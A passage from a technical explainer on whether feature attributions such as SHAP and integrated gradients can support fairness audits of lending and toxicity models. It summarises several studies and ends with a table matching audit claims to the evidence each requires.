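Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result. In one very simple family of models, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution does not match the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time.

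The theorems apply to age, which takes many values, but not to a group code with only two values. The late-payment example above shows that a two-valued code can still receive a misleading attribution of zero when inputs interact.

#### Results on trained networks

Attributions might work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and examined 20 cases per network. They changed each tested feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's response. They then checked whether attributions could predict both whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

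SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. Integrated gradients scored well in some deletion tests, but those tests replace an input with a baseline value, which is close to what the attribution measures. These experiments instead made small changes around the person's actual value.

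#### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one input by up to $\delta$ can change the score by at least $\varepsilon$, and the score never changes by more than $L$ per unit of input. With $n$ random queries, their test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting such a change is at least

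$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. In an example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a chance of over 90%.

A fairness auditor's question is often simple enough to answer by querying the model directly. Testing whether a two-valued group code affects a particular score takes only two queries, one with the recorded code and one with the other code throughout the history. For age, scoring the same history at every age from 18 to 90 takes 73 queries. Some of the resulting histories will be implausible, such as a 20-year-old with a pension, so the auditor should report results for realistic ages separately. Direct queries show how the model responds,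 but not whether that response is justified, and changing age alone misses the effect of features that act as proxies for it.

### Ranking an attribute against its proxies

An audit report may also claim that a model relies more on postcode than on income. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show that such rankings can be unstable when inputs are strongly correlated. They prove that no ranking can match each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put all the inputs in order. If a proxy and a legitimate input are about equally important, an audit of one trained model has roughly a 50% chance of ranking the proxy higher. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

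Caraker and colleagues compare such an audit to a coin flip. The comparison is fair for claims about a lender's training method, but too strong for claims about the model the lender uses. Retraining can produce a model that really does rely more on postcode, but the applicants' decisions came from the existing model. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models, but the average would not describe any individual model.

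It is also unclear how similar in importance the inputs have to be for their rankings to flip. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in effect, rankings flip 48% of the time in one of the paper's simulations and never in another. An auditor who can retrain the model should measure the instability directly.

### What the hate speech study found

Attributions could still be useful for deciding which predictions to investigate. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 variants of common explanation methods, applied to models that classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The comments used in the test mention race, gender or religion.

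Fairness correlation measures how well an attribution method picks out biased predictions. It uses two values for each comment. The first is the attribution with the largest absolute value among the words that identify a group. The second is individual unfairness, which is how much the predicted probability changes when those words are replaced with words for another group. The correlation between the two is calculated separately for each predicted class and group, and the absolute values of these correlations are then averaged.

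These are some of the results for race, on the main dataset:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, size only | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, with direction | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

BERT is a small language model that Wang and colleagues trained for this task, and Qwen3-4B is a larger one that they prompted without further training. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in individual unfairness, but even the best result for Qwen3-4B, 0.32, accounts for only about 10%. The poor results for KernelSHAP matter here because TimeSHAP is based on it.

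A modest correlation can still help an auditor decide where to look. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the highest gradient attributions. Changing the racial group altered the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points for the flagged predictions and 0.09 for the rest. Some of this gap may come from differences between toxic and non-toxic predictions, since the correlation within each class and group was only 0.194.

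A method's general faithfulness did not predict how well it found biased predictions. On BERT, the method with the best faithfulness scores had a fairness correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.66 for occlusion. Wang and colleagues explain that faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, while their unfairness measure covers only the words that identify a group. The tests also delete words, whereas the measure replaces them.

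#### Choosing the fairer model

Wang and colleagues found attributions unreliable for choosing between models. They ranked seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3-4B by average attribution to identity words, then compared the ranking with individual unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as simply measuring individual unfairness on a validation sample, which ranked the Qwen3-4B versions perfectly.

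One likely reason is that training a model to be fairer also changes how attributions behave, so a smaller attribution in one model than in another doesn't necessarily mean a smaller effect. Group gaps were harder to predict, and neither attributions nor gaps in the validation sample ranked the models by their gaps on new comments better than chance. An auditor comparing two lenders' models should therefore use large samples and report uncertainty, even when measuring the gaps directly.

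#### Reducing bias during training

Wang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for large attributions to identity words. This often reduced bias with little loss of accuracy, but not on every measure of bias. In one test on BERT, the gap in false negative rates between racial groups fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, but the accuracy gap between the groups rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%.

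After training with an attribution penalty meant to reduce bias, attention became much worse at finding the remaining biased predictions, especially if the penalty had used attention. Occlusion still worked well. If a developer has used attributions to reduce bias, the auditor should use a different attribution method and check its results by changing the inputs.

#### From comments to event histories

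An auditor could apply the study's basic comparison to event histories, with a group code in place of the identity words. Attributions could help the auditor pick suspicious decisions from millions of records before switching the code in those records. But if the model is available and the code has only two values, switching the code directly takes about as little computation as attribution and measures the code's actual effect.

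The study's results for comments are unlikely to hold for bank histories. A comment usually names a group in a few words, which researchers can replace without changing the rest. A bank history can reveal a person's group through hundreds of payments, and those payments might have been different if the person had belonged to another group. The study's definition of individual unfairness does not include such indirect effects, so even a perfect fairness correlation would not show that a method can find them.

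Wang and colleagues took the largest single attribution in each comment. For a fixed attribute that appears in every event, an auditor should use the attribution for its whole row instead.

Some evidence suggests that the findings apply more widely within text classification. Results were similar for sentiment classification on 1,000 tweets, and when the attributions covered only pronouns instead of the full list of gendered words. Wang and colleagues call for tests in other high-stakes applications. An auditor should measure the fairness correlation on a sample of the lender's own histories before relying on attributions to find biased lending decisions.

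### Attributing the gap itself

Begley and colleagues take a different approach, dividing the gap between groups among the inputs. They multiply each person's score by a positive or negative weight that depends on group, then compute Shapley values for the weighted scores. For a gap in average scores, this reduces to the measure used earlier to compare causal orders:

$$\Phi(i)=\mathbb E[\phi(i)\mid G=B]-\mathbb E[\phi(i)\mid G=A]$$

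where $\phi(i)$ is the ordinary attribution of input $i$. The results must sum to the gap:

$$\sum_i\Phi(i)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid G=B]-\mathbb E[f(X)\mid G=A]$$

The same calculation can give a trace of the gap over time. In the version of the toy lender that uses group membership directly, and where late wages also raise group B's payment measure by 0.3 a month, independent replacement gives:

| Source | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
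|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group membership | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.350 |
| Payments | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.525 |
| Gap | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.875 |

If the lender removes group membership from the inputs, the group membership row falls to zero, but payments still contribute 0.525. Reporting the whole table keeps an auditor from mistaking the zero for evidence of fairness.

Begley and colleagues took a network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 and retrained it so that changing a person's recorded sex no longer changed its output. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and relationship status rose, and the original and retrained networks gave the same prediction for more than 98% of people.

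#### How far this helps

The sum rule prevents a developer from hiding the total gap by making one attribution smaller. But the total is the measured gap, which an auditor could calculate without attributions. The protection therefore depends on honestly reported data about groups and scores.

How to divide a gap among inputs remains open to dispute. As the earlier comparison of causal orders showed, different methods can attribute none, half or all of the same gap to group membership. A developer could choose the method that attributes the least to the protected attribute, and the parts would still add up to the full gap. The auditor should therefore agree on the method before seeing the results.

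A total near zero can also be the sum of large contributions that cancel out. After Begley and colleagues corrected their network for demographic parity, the contributions of sex and relationship status almost exactly offset those of marital status and other inputs. The groups then had similar average scores, but some individuals could still gain or lose a great deal from the correction.

Averages can also hide differences in how a single input affects scores. Suppose income contributes nothing to scores in group A, but adds 0.1 for half of group B and subtracts 0.1 for the other half. Its average attribution is zero in both groups, so comparing the averages shows no difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) addresses this by comparing the whole distribution of attributions in each group.

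Begley and colleagues also give versions for other fairness definitions. For equal opportunity, the averages include only people with a positive true outcome. When there are resolving variables, the calculation compares people who share the same values of those variables, which can leave very few people in each comparison. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) continues this work on explaining group gaps and discusses alternatives to Shapley values whose computing time grows linearly with the number of inputs.

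### Equal outcomes for different reasons

A model can give two groups the same decisions while judging them by different criteria. For example, a lender might approve men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, looked for this pattern in credit, income and mortgage data.

They paired each person with someone from the other group who had the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. They then calculated integrated gradients for both people with the same baseline, because using each group's own average would have created differences in the attributions even if the model treated income identically. They scaled each person's attribution vector to length 1 and took half the distance between the two vectors, which gives 0 for identical explanations and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

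On the German Credit dataset, about 90% of cases had the same prediction but different explanations under three methods meant to equalise outcomes. The figure was 68% for an ordinary network and 17% for a network that Popoola and Sheppard trained to give similar explanations.

The German Credit result is weak evidence that fair outcomes can hide unfair reasoning, because the outcomes were not very fair. The three methods had equalized-odds gaps of 0.18, 0.21 and 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary network. The census income data are a better example, because one method reduced the gap from 0.124 to 0.048, but 93% of cases still had the same prediction and different explanations.

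A model can apply the same criteria to two people and still produce different explanations for them. Suppose a lender gives every applicant one point for owning a home and one for having a permanent job. An applicant with only a home and an applicant with only a permanent job both score one point. Relative to a baseline with neither, their explanations differ by 0.71 on Popoola and Sheppard's scale, which is more than the average of about 0.55 on German Credit. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can affect the score, but they match people only on the financial features. An auditor should calculate the same measure for pairs within each group and check whether the difference between groups is larger.

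Matching people on outcomes only partly separates legitimate risk from unjustified reliance, because people with the same outcome may have had different risks. Two borrowers who both repaid, for example, may have had a 60% and a 95% chance of repaying. Popoola and Sheppard also acknowledge the problem of selective labels. For the fraud model, matching people on recorded fraud would carry any bias in the records into the comparison.

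*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) observes that most explanation-based checks diagnose finished models and do not prevent differences in attributions between groups during training. Even for diagnosis, such a difference needs a follow-up test. To show that a lender weighs employment history differently for men and women, the auditor can change employment history by the same amount in otherwise similar applications from each group and compare the effects on the score.

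### Matching claims to evidence

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that explanations computed after training cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. It defines explanations as fair if their distribution does not depend on the protected attribute among people with the same relevant characteristics. Applying this definition requires deciding which characteristics are relevant, and observational data alone cannot establish whether the protected attribute causes any remaining differences.

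An auditor can still use attributions in a report that states what other evidence supports each claim:

| Claim in the audit report | What an attribution contributes | Evidence the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score responds to the attribute | A reason to check particular people | Scores with the attribute switched throughout each history |
| The attribute acts mainly through older events | The proposed pattern over time | Changes to old and recent cells in the same model, with several baselines and random seeds |
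| The model does not use the attribute directly | Weak support from a zero | A complete list of inputs, or switching tests on a wide range of histories |
| The attribute has no indirect influence through proxies | Almost nothing if computed with independent replacement | A defended causal model and recomputed histories |
| The model raises more false alarms for older people | A reason to measure the rates | False alarm rates by age, with margins of error and reliable outcomes |
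| Biased records explain the model's use of age | Nothing | Random checks that are equally thorough for every age group |
| The model relies on age more than the risk justifies | The size of the reliance, subject to direct tests | Score changes compared with actual risk among otherwise similar people |
| Group membership accounts for a stated part of the gap | A division of the measured gap | The replacement method, the causal order and the range under other defensible choices |
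| Model 1 is fairer than model 2 | Nothing reliable | The same fairness measure for both models on the same large sample |
| The model judges the groups by different criteria | Candidate inputs to examine | Equal changes to those inputs in both groups, with within-group comparisons |
| This applicant would have received a different decision in another group | A possible route for the effect | A counterfactual history, its assumptions and the treatment of past decisions |
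| The model is fair | No proof, whatever the value | A stated definition and time window, measured gaps within tolerance, and tests of any causal claims |
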